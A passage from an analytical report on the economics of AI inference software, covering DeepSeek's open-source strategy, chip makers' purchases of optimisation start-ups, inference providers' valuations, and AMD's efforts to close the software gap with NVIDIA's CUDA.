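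DeepSeek has a more specific reason to help Huawei. According to the transcript, it had computing power equivalent to only about 20,000 H100-class chips in May 2026 and could not buy as many NVIDIA chips as it wanted. In Teece's terms, it had the innovation but lacked an important complementary asset. Liang said that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's 950 chips partly to help Huawei improve its software. If other Chinese companies then buy Ascend chips too, DeepSeek will face more competition for them at first, but Huawei will have more reason to expand production, which may eventually give DeepSeek more chips to choose from.

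Liang's own explanation is mostly about keeping his team together, which he told investors was DeepSeek's only essential interest. He said a shared belief in open source helped to do that, and claimed to lose nothing by open-sourcing. According to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), another edited version of the transcript, he was willing to show even Alibaba and Moonshot how to reproduce DeepSeek's work.

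Liang said that open source does no harm to a company content with a sixfold profit, but would hurt one that wanted a hundredfold. A server returns six times its price, before electricity and other costs, if it pays for itself in ten months and lasts five years. A rival that hosts DeepSeek's models has to match DeepSeek's low price, and can make money only if its software is nearly as efficient. Companies with closed models also face pressure to cut prices, because their customers can switch to an open model that many hosts can run cheaply.

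DeepSeek has kept some of its software private. Its February 2025 releases did not include HAI-LLM, the in-house framework it used to train V3. In April 2025 it also decided not to publish its complete serving engine, which it had built from an early copy of vLLM. It said the engine depended too heavily on internal tools and that it didn't have enough staff to maintain a public version, and it promised to contribute individual features to existing projects instead. These reasons are plausible, but the decision also left competitors to work out for themselves how to combine the published components.

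DeepSeek can also choose who gets its work first. The investor newsletter *Deep|NVDA* (FUNDA, 2026) cites press reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not NVIDIA or AMD, early access to V4 so that it could optimise its software before the release. If the reports are right, Huawei had a head start of perhaps a few weeks with a model whose weights anyone could soon download.

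## Companies that sold faster software

DeepSeek can give its kernels away because it earns its money by selling tokens. Other companies have sold their optimisations, either as software for customers' own chips or through a faster, cheaper service for running open models. The prices buyers and investors have paid for these companies give a rough idea of what skill at optimising software is worth.

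### Start-ups that chip makers bought

Between 2016 and 2026, chip makers bought at least seven start-ups that specialised in making AI models run faster. Qualcomm disclosed what it paid for Modular. The other prices come from press reports.

| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana | Intel | August 2016 | $350–400 million | Intel dropped its software and later its chips |
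| Nod.ai | AMD | October 2023 | not published | The team joined AMD and kept working on open-source compilers |
| Deci | NVIDIA | Spring 2024 | about $300 million | The team joined NVIDIA |
| OctoAI | NVIDIA | September 2024 | about $250 million | NVIDIA closed the service about a month later |
| Brium | AMD | June 2025 | not published | The team joined AMD |
| CentML | NVIDIA | June 2025 | more than $400 million | The team joined NVIDIA |
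| Modular | Qualcomm | July 2026 | about $3.1 billion | Qualcomm kept all the main products |

Apart from Nervana, which was also designing a chip, these start-ups sold mostly software. Deci's software searched for model designs that needed less computation for the same accuracy, and CentML's tuned models to run more cheaply on GPUs. Nod.ai's engineers had helped to build IREE, an open-source compiler. According to maderix, AMD used IREE for an entry in the MLPerf speed contest in April 2025, so the engineers' work remained useful after Nod.ai was sold.

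OctoAI's founders had created TVM, an open-source compiler that tries many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. The company first sold optimisation tools, then began running open models for customers before it was acquired. Investors had put in about $130 million, so if the reported price is right, they got back about twice their money. CentML had raised only about $30 million, and its investors probably did much better.

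### What Qualcomm bought with Modular

Chris Lattner and Tim Davis, who had both worked on Google's AI chips, founded Modular in 2022. According to *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*, they wanted to build one layer of software that would get the most out of any maker's chips. Modular developed a programming language, Mojo, and a serving engine, MAX. It was in the awkward position of competing with software that its partners NVIDIA, AMD and Amazon wrote themselves.

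In September 2025, Modular raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. On 24 June 2026, Qualcomm agreed to buy it for up to 19.2 million Qualcomm shares, worth $3.92 billion according to *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push* (Rooprai, 2026). When the deal closed on 28 July, it was worth about $3.1 billion, according to a quarterly report from Qualcomm (2026). Qualcomm had issued about 18 million shares, and its share price had fallen roughly 15% since the announcement. The final price was still almost twice Modular's valuation ten months earlier.

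Much of what Qualcomm paid was for Modular's people. Modular had about 150 employees, so the price was about $20 million per employee. Shares worth about $700 million, more than a fifth of the total, went to certain executives on condition that they work for Qualcomm for four years.

Qualcomm needed a way to produce good kernels for its own chips without writing each one by hand. It did not need to pay for Modular's fastest kernels, because Modular had already published them, and its record matrix kernel was written for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Writing kernels by hand quickly becomes a lot of work. In maderix's example, a company that runs five types of model on four kinds of chip, with three number formats and four ranges of batch size, has 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations to optimise. A good compiler can generate code for most of them.

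NAND Research calls the price steep but argues that owning this layer of software justifies paying more than Modular was worth on its own. The software could make it less risky for customers to choose a chip that isn't NVIDIA's. Qualcomm was also under pressure to find new customers, as its revenue from phone chips fell by 20% in the year to the June 2026 quarter, partly because of a memory shortage. It is trying to expand into data centres.

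Modular was a much larger purchase for Qualcomm than CentML had been for NVIDIA. Modular cost nearly a third of Qualcomm's $9.9 billion revenue for that quarter, while CentML's reported price was around 1% of the about $44 billion NVIDIA had taken in during the quarter before it bought the company. NVIDIA already had CUDA and its libraries, so it could gain only a little from another optimisation team. Qualcomm had far less data-centre software of its own.

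In a press release, Qualcomm (2026) says that Mojo, MAX and Modular's cloud service will continue, and that Lattner will run advanced AI software for the whole company. It also promises to keep supporting other makers' chips. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* says it will be key for Modular to be able to support those chips under an owner that sells its own AI chips. Qualcomm's rivals may be reluctant to help, and Qualcomm may put its own chips first when engineers are scarce. Lattner once argued that a solution had to come from outside the big technology companies.

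These sales suggest that optimisation is a valuable skill but a difficult business on its own. Chip makers kept paying for the teams, yet none of the seven start-ups grew into a large independent software company. Their customers could get fairly good kernels free from NVIDIA or open-source projects, so they would pay only for the improvement over those. A chip maker owns the complementary asset, the chips themselves, and can benefit from a better compiler on every chip it sells.

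The list leaves out start-ups that failed without finding a buyer, and including them would make the business look worse. But a company can also sell early because it gets a good offer. Modular was probably not short of money, since it had raised $250 million less than a year before its sale.

### Companies that run open models for customers

Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten run open-weight models on GPUs and charge customers for tokens or GPU time. They can all download the same models and rent similar chips, so software is one of the few ways any of them can be cheaper or faster than the others.

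Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates annualised revenue at about $1 billion for Together AI, $800 million for Fireworks and $600 million for Baseten in its note *Wafer's Continuous Optimization Moat*. Fireworks itself reported $1 billion in July 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026). Investors have valued these companies far more highly than the compiler start-ups. The table includes Modal, which also rents out computing for AI.

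| Company | Earlier valuation | Later valuation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | $13 billion (June 2026) | $30 billion (December 2026) | 2.3× in six months |
| Fireworks | $17.5 billion (July 2026) | $30–40 billion (sought in October 2026) | 1.7–2.3× in three months |
| Modal | $4.65 billion | $15.75 billion | 3.4× in five months |

Better software can't be the main reason for these increases, because a lead over rivals would raise one company's value and not everyone's. OctoAI ran a similar service in 2024, and Baseten is now worth 120 times OctoAI's reported price. OctoAI's founders, who created TVM, are unlikely to have been that much worse at optimisation. Demand has changed far more than optimisation skill. *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Baseten's recurring revenue tripled between its June and December funding rounds, as more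 companies moved from closed models to open ones.

Baseten's existing customers have also increased their spending. The company puts its net dollar retention above 400%, according to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*. This usually means that customers from a year ago, including any who have left, now spend more than four times as much in total. Baseten also reported 20-fold revenue growth. If both figures cover the same year, older customers account for at least a fifth of its revenue, and most of the rest comes from new ones. Customers evidently aren't leaving in large numbers, but the figures don't show whether they stay for the speed.

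Customers may stay with a provider for reasons other than speed. Sacra says Baseten also provides monitoring, billing and software that adds GPUs when traffic rises. Nexithon Technologies argues that these companies' ability to keep charging for their services will depend on trust. In October 2026, Fireworks disclosed that an intruder had used its internal credentials to reach data in some customers' evaluation jobs. A customer with a private model might well care more about such a breach than about a 10% difference in speed.

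### What a low price shows about software

Prices have been falling quickly. Baseten said in *Announcing our Series F* (June 2026) that its revenue had grown 20-fold in a year and its volume 40-fold, so its average revenue per unit of work fell by half. Some of this drop could be due to a shift towards smaller models, but it also fits with customers receiving much of the benefit from faster chips and software.

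A seller with a low price does not necessarily have better software. The cost of producing tokens depends on the chip's rental price as well as its speed:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip / millions of tokens per hour

Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour and produces 2,790 tokens per second, the decode speed that SGLang's team reached on DeepSeek's model in May 2025. That is about 10 million tokens an hour, at $0.20 per million. A company could cut this cost to about $0.15 with software 1.3 times as fast, or with ordinary software and a 23% discount on the GPU. A company with neither advantage could still charge $0.15 if it used investors' money to cover the loss of about five cents per million tokens.

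All three explanations are plausible for companies that have raised billions of dollars, some of it from NVIDIA, their main supplier. Techzine reports that NVIDIA contributed about $150 million of the $300 million that Baseten raised in January 2026, and NVIDIA invested again in December. Baseten and Fireworks are private and do not have to publish their margins, so outsiders can't easily tell efficient software from cheap chips or subsidised prices.

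The type of chip can matter more than any of these. Wafer, a small company that runs open models on AMD chips, reported that GLM 5.2 ran on AMD's MI355X at about 80% of its speed on NVIDIA's B200, for less than half the cost. Each token would then cost less than 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%, of what it costs on the B200. To match that cost per token on the B200, a rival would need software at least 1.6 times as fast. FlashAttention-4 was at most 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, and only on attention. But Wafer had to optimise its software to reach that speed on the AMD chip, so its saving came from both the chip and the software.

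List prices also cover only part of the market. Nexithon Technologies says most of Fireworks's traffic is custom work, and Fireworks puts the share at more than 95%. Its customers include Uber, Shopify and Notion. Comparing what sellers charge for one popular model would be a poor guide to what such customers pay, or to how well Fireworks runs their models.

### Whether constant improvement is enough

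Sacra thinks Wafer can defend its business only by finding new optimisations faster than others copy the old ones. Wafer says it raised Kimi 2.5's throughput 11.3-fold on AMD chips and sped up DeepSeek V3.2 from 38.5 to 200.8 tokens per second. These figures measure improvement over the original software, not a lead over competitors, and a fivefold speed-up is much easier to get if that software was poorly tuned for AMD.

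A seller's lead can be estimated as lead = g^L, where g is how many times faster its software gets each year and L is how many years rivals take to catch up. Suppose the seller triples its software's speed every year, which is very fast. vLLM added DeepSeek's published attention kernel within a week, and with a one-week lag the seller would be only 2% ahead. SGLang's team needed about nine weeks to reach the same range as DeepSeek's whole service. If rivals took that long to match each improvement, the lead would be 1.21×, enough to undercut them by about 17% at the same margin, but the seller would have to keep up the pace every year.

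Secrecy would make the lag longer, but rivals can still read the same research papers and hire the same engineers, and the public engines keep improving. Sacra also expects Wafer's advantage to narrow because part of it comes from AMD's immature software. As that software improves, other companies will be able to use the same cheap chips without Wafer's expertise.

Sellers' speed claims are weak evidence of a lasting lead. In September 2025, Baseten claimed up to 50% faster performance than competing products, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI inference startup Baseten closes $150M investment backed by CapitalG* (2025). That figure is a best case, from a comparison the company chose. To keep a real 1.5× lead, a seller that tripled its speed every year would have to stay more than four months ahead of its best rival.

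Revenue figures offer little evidence that optimisation alone makes a large business. Wafer's product is closest to pure optimisation, and Sacra estimates its annualised revenue at $8 million, less than a seventieth of Baseten's. Wafer is probably at an earlier stage, so this doesn't show that its approach will fail. The larger companies also work hard on speed, but they can spread the cost of each improvement over many more customers and GPUs.

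Together AI now wants to automate the process. Its *Polymorphic Inference* describes a compiler that uses AI agents to keep retuning the software as models, traffic and chips change. If the compiler works, the company could optimise for each customer's workload, possibly better than a general open engine would. But competitors can use coding agents too, and may then need fewer scarce experts to catch up.

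### Luminal

Investors are still funding new companies of this kind. Luminal raised $23 million in November 2026, about a year after a first round of $5.3 million (Wheatley, 2026, *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup*). Its compiler tries many ways of running a model on a given chip, times each one and generates code for the fastest. Luminal also runs models on its own cloud service, so customers do not have to set up the compiler or choose a chip.

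Luminal presents this as a way around CUDA, since customers could move to cheaper chips without rewriting their code. The plan closely resembles OctoAI's, which also combined a compiler that searched for fast kernels with a service for running models. Luminal has a much larger market than OctoAI had in 2024, and customers have more reason to look for alternatives to NVIDIA, but its competitors are also much larger. Luminal has raised a little over $28 million in total, less than 1% of what Baseten raised in December 2026 alone.

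## NVIDIA's CUDA against AMD's ROCm

AMD has offered ROCm, its largely open-source counterpart to CUDA, since 2016. It includes a compiler, libraries and tools for AMD's GPUs. But most AI developers still write for NVIDIA first, almost two decades after CUDA came out in 2007. By comparison, NVIDIA needed only six or seven months to copy the fastest convolution methods of 2014 and 2015.

People in the industry often call CUDA a moat, an advantage that rivals would need years to copy or make irrelevant. Fast kernels are only one part of that advantage.

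### What a rival with equally fast kernels would still lack

| Part of CUDA's advantage | What NVIDIA has | AMD's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast kernels | Tuned kernels for most new models at launch | Level on some models, far behind on others |
| Breadth of libraries | Software for networking, caching and other tasks around the model | Some functions late or missing |
| Testing and reliability | Automatic tests that keep faulty code out of the public engines | Fewer such tests, and too few chips to run them |
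| Tools | Mature programs for measuring and debugging kernels | New tools built around AI agents |
| Trained engineers | Many more, inside and outside the company | A few small expert teams |
| Customers' existing code | Years of kernels written for its hardware | Has to help customers convert or rewrite them |
| Installed base | The chips that most developers already use | Growing through a few very large orders |

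AMD's libraries lacked a simple copying function. During long conversations, a serving engine can move part of the KV cache to the server's ordinary memory and fetch it back later, which is quicker than recomputing it. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, ROCm had no function for copying many blocks at once until version 7.14, so vLLM had to copy them one after another. A faster attention kernel would not have fixed this. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra reported in *AgentX* (2026) that in a test with the MiniMax M3 model, all of NVIDIA's best setups used ordinary memory in this way above 20 simultaneous sessions, while none of AMD's did.

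Ordinary PyTorch code usually runs on either company's chips, and AMD's programming language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA. Kernels tuned for NVIDIA's hardware are harder to move to AMD's. LMCache, a free program that stores KV caches, had a feature that relied on FlashInfer, a kernel library that works only with CUDA. Developers had to write replacements for three kernels before AMD users could use the feature.

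AMD also has fewer people to do such work. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026), Shan, Nishball and Xie note that MoRI, AMD's library for moving data between GPUs, depends on five or six engineers, who are also responsible for a long list of planned improvements.

The installed base is probably the hardest part to copy, because it supports all the others. NVIDIA took in $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026. Because so many of its chips are in use, developers have good reason to test on them first, so they find bugs sooner and more engineers learn CUDA. When MiniMax M3 came out, vLLM had separate model code for NVIDIA and AMD chips. Only the NVIDIA version supported speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. On AMD chips, vLLM stopped with an error if a user turned it on.

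### SemiAnalysis's three verdicts

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, has changed its mind about AMD's software twice. In December 2024 it thought AMD had no chance of closing the gap with NVIDIA. The software was broken. For many months SemiAnalysis reported more bugs than anyone else, and dozens of AMD engineers worked through its reports. In April 2025 it saw a real chance of success, mainly because AMD's leaders had begun to treat software as urgent. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, quickly arranged a call with SemiAnalysis and later adopted many of its suggestions.

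By July 2026, Shan and colleagues thought AMD had a great chance of success if it could fix the slow production of its new rack systems and the shortage of GPUs for its own software teams. AMD had moved its work from a separate copy of vLLM into the official version, and was getting new models to run much sooner. They also thought AI coding agents would help AMD make up for having fewer engineers.

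The shortage affects testing in particular. Open-source projects run automated tests on every proposed change, and a change cannot be merged until it passes the gating tests. If a test runs only on NVIDIA's chips, a developer can break AMD support without noticing. AMD wanted vLLM to have at least 90% as much gating coverage for AMD chips as for NVIDIA's by AMD's July 2026 event. It missed the target after managers moved clusters from the vLLM team to other work. AMD's network card had no equivalent of the nightly tests that NVIDIA's card gets on Kubernetes, the software most companies use to manage large deployments.

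AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips for its developers that month and another 6,000 later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimated that AMD's developers would still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that NVIDIA's have. Coding agents make the shortage worse, because each agent needs GPUs to test its code and one engineer can run dozens of agents.

Without enough tests, software can produce wrong output as well as run slowly. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), by engineers from AMD and the company Embedded LLM, describes a bug on the older MI300X that made the engine misread 8-bit numbers in the KV cache. MiniMax M3 got 1% of the answers right on a maths test before the fix and 96% after it. In another case, GPUs exchanged data at a healthy speed but the model's output was nonsense, which a speed benchmark alone would have missed. NVIDIA's software has such bugs too. Its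 TensorRT-LLM engine crashed in five of seven AgentX runs until engineers removed some faulty kernels from the set available to it.

SemiAnalysis is involved in the work it judges. Its staff advise AMD, write fixes for the public engines and run a benchmark that AMD's tuning agents use as a target. Still, it was willing to say in 2024 that AMD had no chance, and its July 2026 criticisms are specific enough for AMD to dispute.

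### Gains of 7.7×, 19× and 110×

The benchmark, InferenceX, automatically measures how fast chips from both companies run popular open models. Its older tests use random prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The table shows some of the 2026 gains on the MI355X, AMD's main competitor to the B200. The speeds count both input and output tokens, except for MiniMax M3's, which count only output tokens.

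| Model | Engine | Period | Tokens per second per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | vLLM 0.16 to 0.18 | 1 to 26 March | 349 → 2,687 | 7.7× |
| Qwen3.5 | SGLang 0.5.8 to 0.5.12 | 20 February to 19 May | 192 → 3,660 | 19× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang | 26 days in spring | 20 → 2,256 | 110× |
| MiniMax M3 | vLLM | Launch to September | 298 → 624 | 2.1× |

The chip stayed the same throughout, so all of these gains came from software and settings. They are so large mostly because the starting points were poor. SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's first speed as 20 tokens per second. At the firm's estimated cost of $1.48 an hour for an MI355X, that comes to about $21 per million tokens, a price at which hardly anyone would have run the model. After the 26 days, the cost had fallen to $0.18 per million tokens.

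The Kimi K2.5 gain shows that a fast kernel can go unused because it doesn't support a model's configuration. The model has 64 attention heads. When an operator splits it across eight GPUs, each one handles eight heads, but the fast kernel in AITER, AMD's library of tuned kernels, accepted only 16 or 128. vLLM therefore fell back on a much slower general kernel. According to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, AMD fixed this by repeating the eight heads to fill 16 places. This doubles the attention arithmetic, but the kernel is still far faster than the general one.

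The 7.7× gain compares the highest throughput on each date, which came from eight GPUs on the first date and four on the second. With eight GPUs on both dates, the gain was 12× for four simultaneous requests and 4.7× for 64. AMD had also been tuning its 4-bit matrix kernels, so the fix does not account for the whole improvement.

The 19× gain for Qwen3.5 applies only when each user receives 40 tokens per second. The February setup could not go above 41, so it was near its limit at that speed. At 20 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* gives a gain of 3.9×. According to the page, most of the improvement came from three kernel changes, but AMD's engineers measured gains in total throughput of only 30%, 4.6% and 1.9% from them, or about 1.4× combined. This comparison is rough because the tests used different settings, but a large part of the gain probably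 came from other changes, such as running each copy of the model on two or four GPUs instead of eight.

MiniMax M3 started from a better position and gained less, but the gain reached 3.1× with fewer simultaneous requests and 4.45× with 4-bit numbers. One change sped up a kernel that selects parts of the context by up to 48.9%, but improved the whole service by only about 3.3%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel probably took less than a tenth of the running time.

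AMD's engineers are still finding easy improvements. EconoTimes' *AMD Tuning Lifts MI350X FlexAttention FP16 Throughput Up to 2.63x* reports a December 2026 result from the MI350X, which is closely related to the MI355X. AMD made an attention kernel up to 2.63 times as fast by changing two settings, the number of thread groups and the depth of software pipelining. In one full workload, the time for attention fell from 27 to 16 milliseconds.

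None of these figures puts AMD ahead of NVIDIA. After the Kimi K2.5 fix, the MI355X reached 67% of the B200's peak throughput. It had reached 9% of that same figure 25 days earlier. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected GPUs, was still about five times as fast per GPU as the MI355X.

### The remaining gap in August 2026

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis introduced AgentX, a harder test that replays 393 recorded AI agent sessions, mostly coding. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so the result depends heavily on how well the engine stores and finds KV caches. Quilici and colleagues reported these results for the MI355X.

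| Model | With vLLM or SGLang | With AMD's own engine, ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | As good value as a B200 running vLLM until 21 August, then worse | Lower latency than a B200 running vLLM, but not than one running SGLang |
| Kimi K3 | Unusable in the first week on vLLM | Better value than a GB300 rack running vLLM at latencies of 40 to 60 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 | Up to 5 times the cost at 150 tokens per second per user | Better value than a GB300 rack in part of the range |
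| Qwen3.5 | Less than a twentieth of NVIDIA's performance at 90 tokens per second per user | not given |
| MiniMax M3 | Far behind | not given |

The largest ratios call for the same caution as AMD's 19× gain. In May's test with short prompts, the MI355X could give each Qwen3.5 user at most 75 tokens per second. At 90 tokens per second, it was probably close to its limit, which would exaggerate the gap. The MI355X is still a poor choice for a customer that needs such speeds, whatever the reason for the gap.

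Quilici and colleagues say that NVIDIA would be cheaper for running GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second even if AMD's chip were free. AMD costs five times as much per token, so its customers would have to cut their hourly costs by 80% to match NVIDIA. A free chip would not save that much if, as their claim implies, power, hosting and other running costs make up more than 20% of the hourly cost.

AMD had done much better on GLM-5, an earlier version of this model. With short prompts, its MI355X was up to 40% cheaper per token than NVIDIA's B200. AMD reached that point 14 weeks after GLM-5 came out, and by August the model's developers had released GLM 5.2 and 5.3. In *Performance per dollar is getting faster and cheaper* (2026), Ye, who works at Wafer, describes AMD as always playing catch-up, because a newer model often arrives before engineers have finished optimising for the last one.

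The same thing happened with MiniMax M3 within one summer. On the day the model was released, AMD had a working setup that ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs. With DeepSeek R1, it had trailed NVIDIA by many months on such setups. By late July, using ATOM, AMD had caught up with the B200 on M3. But AMD's engineers had tuned for short prompts, which Quilici and colleagues blame on the incentives of AMD's managers. When AgentX introduced long sessions a month later, NVIDIA was far ahead again. By September, AMD's engineers had run M3 through AgentX on vLLM, combining 4-bit numbers with speculative decoding, and planned to use that result as the baseline for further tuning.

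NVIDIA and AMD were closer on DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, NVIDIA and Inferact, a company whose engineers work on vLLM, improved the B200's performance enough to change the ranking within a week. NVIDIA's software can also be the weaker of the two. On Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X was well ahead of the B200 until developers fixed a limitation in vLLM. The model is too large for a single B200 server, and vLLM could not at first combine speculative decoding with the method for splitting the model across several servers.

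AMD looks better in tests with shorter, simpler tasks. StorageReview reports that in version 6.0 of the MLPerf contest, the MI355X matched the B200 on one Llama 2 70B test and reached 92% to 104% of the B300's speed across three. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so engineers have had years to tune it. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) found AMD's chip about 1.3 times as fast on two models and 14% slower on Kimi K2.6. In one of AMD's two wins, both chips ran vLLM, so the result did not depend on ATOM.

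AMD's MI355X can be a third faster than NVIDIA's B200 on one model and many times slower than NVIDIA's chips on another. Hardware differences could hardly cause such a wide range, so most of it must come from how much work engineers have put into each model and type of request.

### Why ATOM helps fewer customers

AMD built the ATOM inference engine for its own chips, much as NVIDIA built TensorRT-LLM. ATOM is usually AMD's fastest engine, and it lets the company's engineers try ideas without waiting for outside maintainers to review them. But few companies use it in production. Quilici and colleagues name only a small advertising unit at Alibaba as a user, and say Alibaba's main Qwen team does not use it.

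When AMD merges an improvement upstream, customers get it the next time they update vLLM or SGLang. The Kimi K2.5 fix, for example, shipped in vLLM 0.18. To use an improvement that exists only in ATOM, a company would have to switch its service to that engine, test everything again and give up some features. In July 2026, ATOM could not move KV caches to ordinary memory or disk, interpret a model's requests to use tools, or spread experts over many GPUs. AMD has since added some of these features. ATOM's win over the GB300 rack therefore shows what the MI355X can do, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* points out that most customers cannot yet deploy the winning setup.

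AMD also designed ATOM for single requests, and it had trouble with long sessions. In one test with DeepSeek V4, ATOM could reuse cached data for only 5.6% of the input. It had found most of the matching data but discarded it because one small part of each cache was missing. After AMD changed which parts ATOM keeps, the share rose to 96%.

Some of the work on ATOM reaches other users because ATOM, vLLM and SGLang all use AITER's kernels. *Scaling MiniMax-M3 Inference with Distributed Serving and Operator Co-Design* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD's tuning of M3 with ATOM and AITER in July. By September, AITER kernels also accounted for several of M3's gains in vLLM.

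AMD sometimes needs NVIDIA's permission to work upstream. NVIDIA maintains NIXL, a free library that engines use to send KV caches between GPUs, and AMD had been keeping its own copy. NVIDIA's maintainers told SemiAnalysis at a conference in March 2026 that they would accept code for AMD's chips. AMD submitted it in May, and they merged it on 4 June. A year earlier, NVIDIA had said it would not help AMD adapt its copy of another communication library to a planned redesign.

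### New instructions for the MI455X

AMD's next chip, the MI455X, makes much of this tuning obsolete. Its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, according to Shan and colleagues. Threads run in groups of 32 instead of 64, the caches have a new layout, and a separate circuit copies data into on-chip memory. AMD has to write and test new kernels while maintaining the old ones, with the same shortage of chips.

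NVIDIA's customers went through a similar change when Blackwell could not run kernels written for the H100. But Rubin's instruction set is very similar to Blackwell's, so NVIDIA can reuse far more of its existing work this time.

In July 2026, the software for the MI455X was far from complete. AMD's engineers had proposed well over a hundred changes to its kernel libraries since spring, and had closed about a quarter of them without merging. PyTorch's support for the chip left out many of the fastest kernels. No public engine could yet spread a model's experts across a whole rack of MI455X chips, and AMD had put off nightly public tests until October.

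The redesign may help AMD in the longer run. The new instructions closely resemble those of the H100, so engineers who know NVIDIA's chips may find the MI455X easier to program. It can also run models in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which the MI355X does not support. Many developers publish 4-bit models in NVFP4, and AMD's customers will no longer need to convert them.

By November, AMD had fast software for at least one model. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports AMD's figure of 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 in an MLPerf test, up to 30% more than NVIDIA's published result for Vera Rubin. AMD chose the comparison, and the model had been public for almost two years. The test was also offline, meaning that no user is waiting and the chip can process requests in whatever order is fastest. The result does not show that AMD has caught up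 on long agent sessions.

### Racks, networks and memory

Even with perfect software, a customer would have had only eight MI355X chips in each fast network, compared with 72 GPUs in an NVIDIA NVL72 rack. This matters for mixture-of-experts models. With eight GPUs, each GPU has to hold 32 of the 256 experts in a DeepSeek-R1 layer, but with 64 it holds only four, which leaves more memory for KV caches and allows larger batches. NVIDIA reports that spreading a related model's experts across more GPUs gave up to 2.28 times the output per GPU.

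The benefit of NVIDIA's racks depends on having suitable kernels. In August, NVIDIA's ordinary B200 and B300 servers were better value than its racks for running MiniMax M3, partly because nobody had tuned the kernels for spreading that model across so many GPUs.

AMD's rival to NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack is Helios, which connects 72 MI455X chips (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026, *AMD's Instinct MI455X*). AMD links the chips with standard switches bought from Broadcom and uses only 432 of each switch's 512 connections. NVIDIA designs its own switch to suit a 72-GPU rack exactly.

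Helios has also been hard to manufacture. Its signals weaken on the way to the switches, so up to 85% of the links need an extra chip to restore them, which can add more than 550 chips to each rack. Each rack also has many loose internal cables, which workers can damage during assembly. NVIDIA had trouble with similar cables in its Blackwell racks and removed them from its Rubin racks, but too late for AMD to do the same.

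AMD's weakness lies outside the chip itself. Its MI455X has more memory than NVIDIA's Rubin (432 GB against 288 GB) and a higher peak speed on 8-bit numbers (20,000 TFLOPS against 17,500). But NVIDIA has more influence over suppliers. It got memory makers to rework their newest product to run faster than the industry standard, which removed much of AMD's planned advantage in bandwidth. Shan and colleagues expected NVIDIA to have Rubin working at scale before AMD had Helios.

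### AMD's large customers

NVIDIA captures part of its software's value through higher chip prices. Ye puts the average price of a B300 at about 2.75 times that of an MI355X, although he considers the hardware comparable. At that ratio, an MI355X produces cheaper tokens if it runs at more than 36% of the B300's speed. Ye's company sells models running on AMD chips, so he has reason to stress the difference. But if the two chips were equally easy to use, their prices would presumably be closer.

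The largest AI companies can benefit from the lower price more easily than others because they write their own serving software and have engineers who can fill the gaps in ROCm. ATOM's missing features therefore matter less to them. Anthropic has announced that it will deploy two gigawatts of AMD's chips, and its head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude to get its own engine running on them.

Even a customer as large as Microsoft stopped buying AMD's AI chips after the MI300X, because of poor software and unreliable memory, and skipped the next two models. Microsoft now plans to install AMD's Helios racks, and Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be their main user.

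OpenAI and Meta also have a financial reason to buy from AMD, which has promised them shares. Shan and colleagues calculate that these could be worth about 105% of what the two pay for AMD's Helios racks, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company. The orders are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI and Meta think ROCm is as good as CUDA.

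Most of Meta's order is for a smaller version of the MI455X, with half the computing circuits and half the memory stacks. Meta's recommender teams chose it before the company set up TBD Lab, which builds its large language models. Shan and colleagues say TBD Lab has no interest in the smaller chip and will strongly prefer Rubin unless Meta switches to the full MI455X.

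## Kernels kept secret at Google, Anthropic and other labs

AMD's engineers do much of their work in public, so anyone can see how far they are behind NVIDIA. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also write kernels for their own models but keep many of them private, so rivals can't download or time them. Some of these private kernels run on chips that the lab helped to design. If any lead in AI software lasts for years, it probably comes from private kernels like these.

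### Designing the model, the kernels and the chip together

Google designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google's XLA compiler generates code for it, and programmers can write faster kernels by hand in a language called Pallas.

A TPU multiplies matrices on a grid of arithmetic cells. The chip loads the weights into the cells, and each cell multiplies and adds as the inputs flow through. On Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, the grid is 256 by 256 cells. The XLA compiler pads smaller matrices with zeros, which leaves some cells doing useless work.

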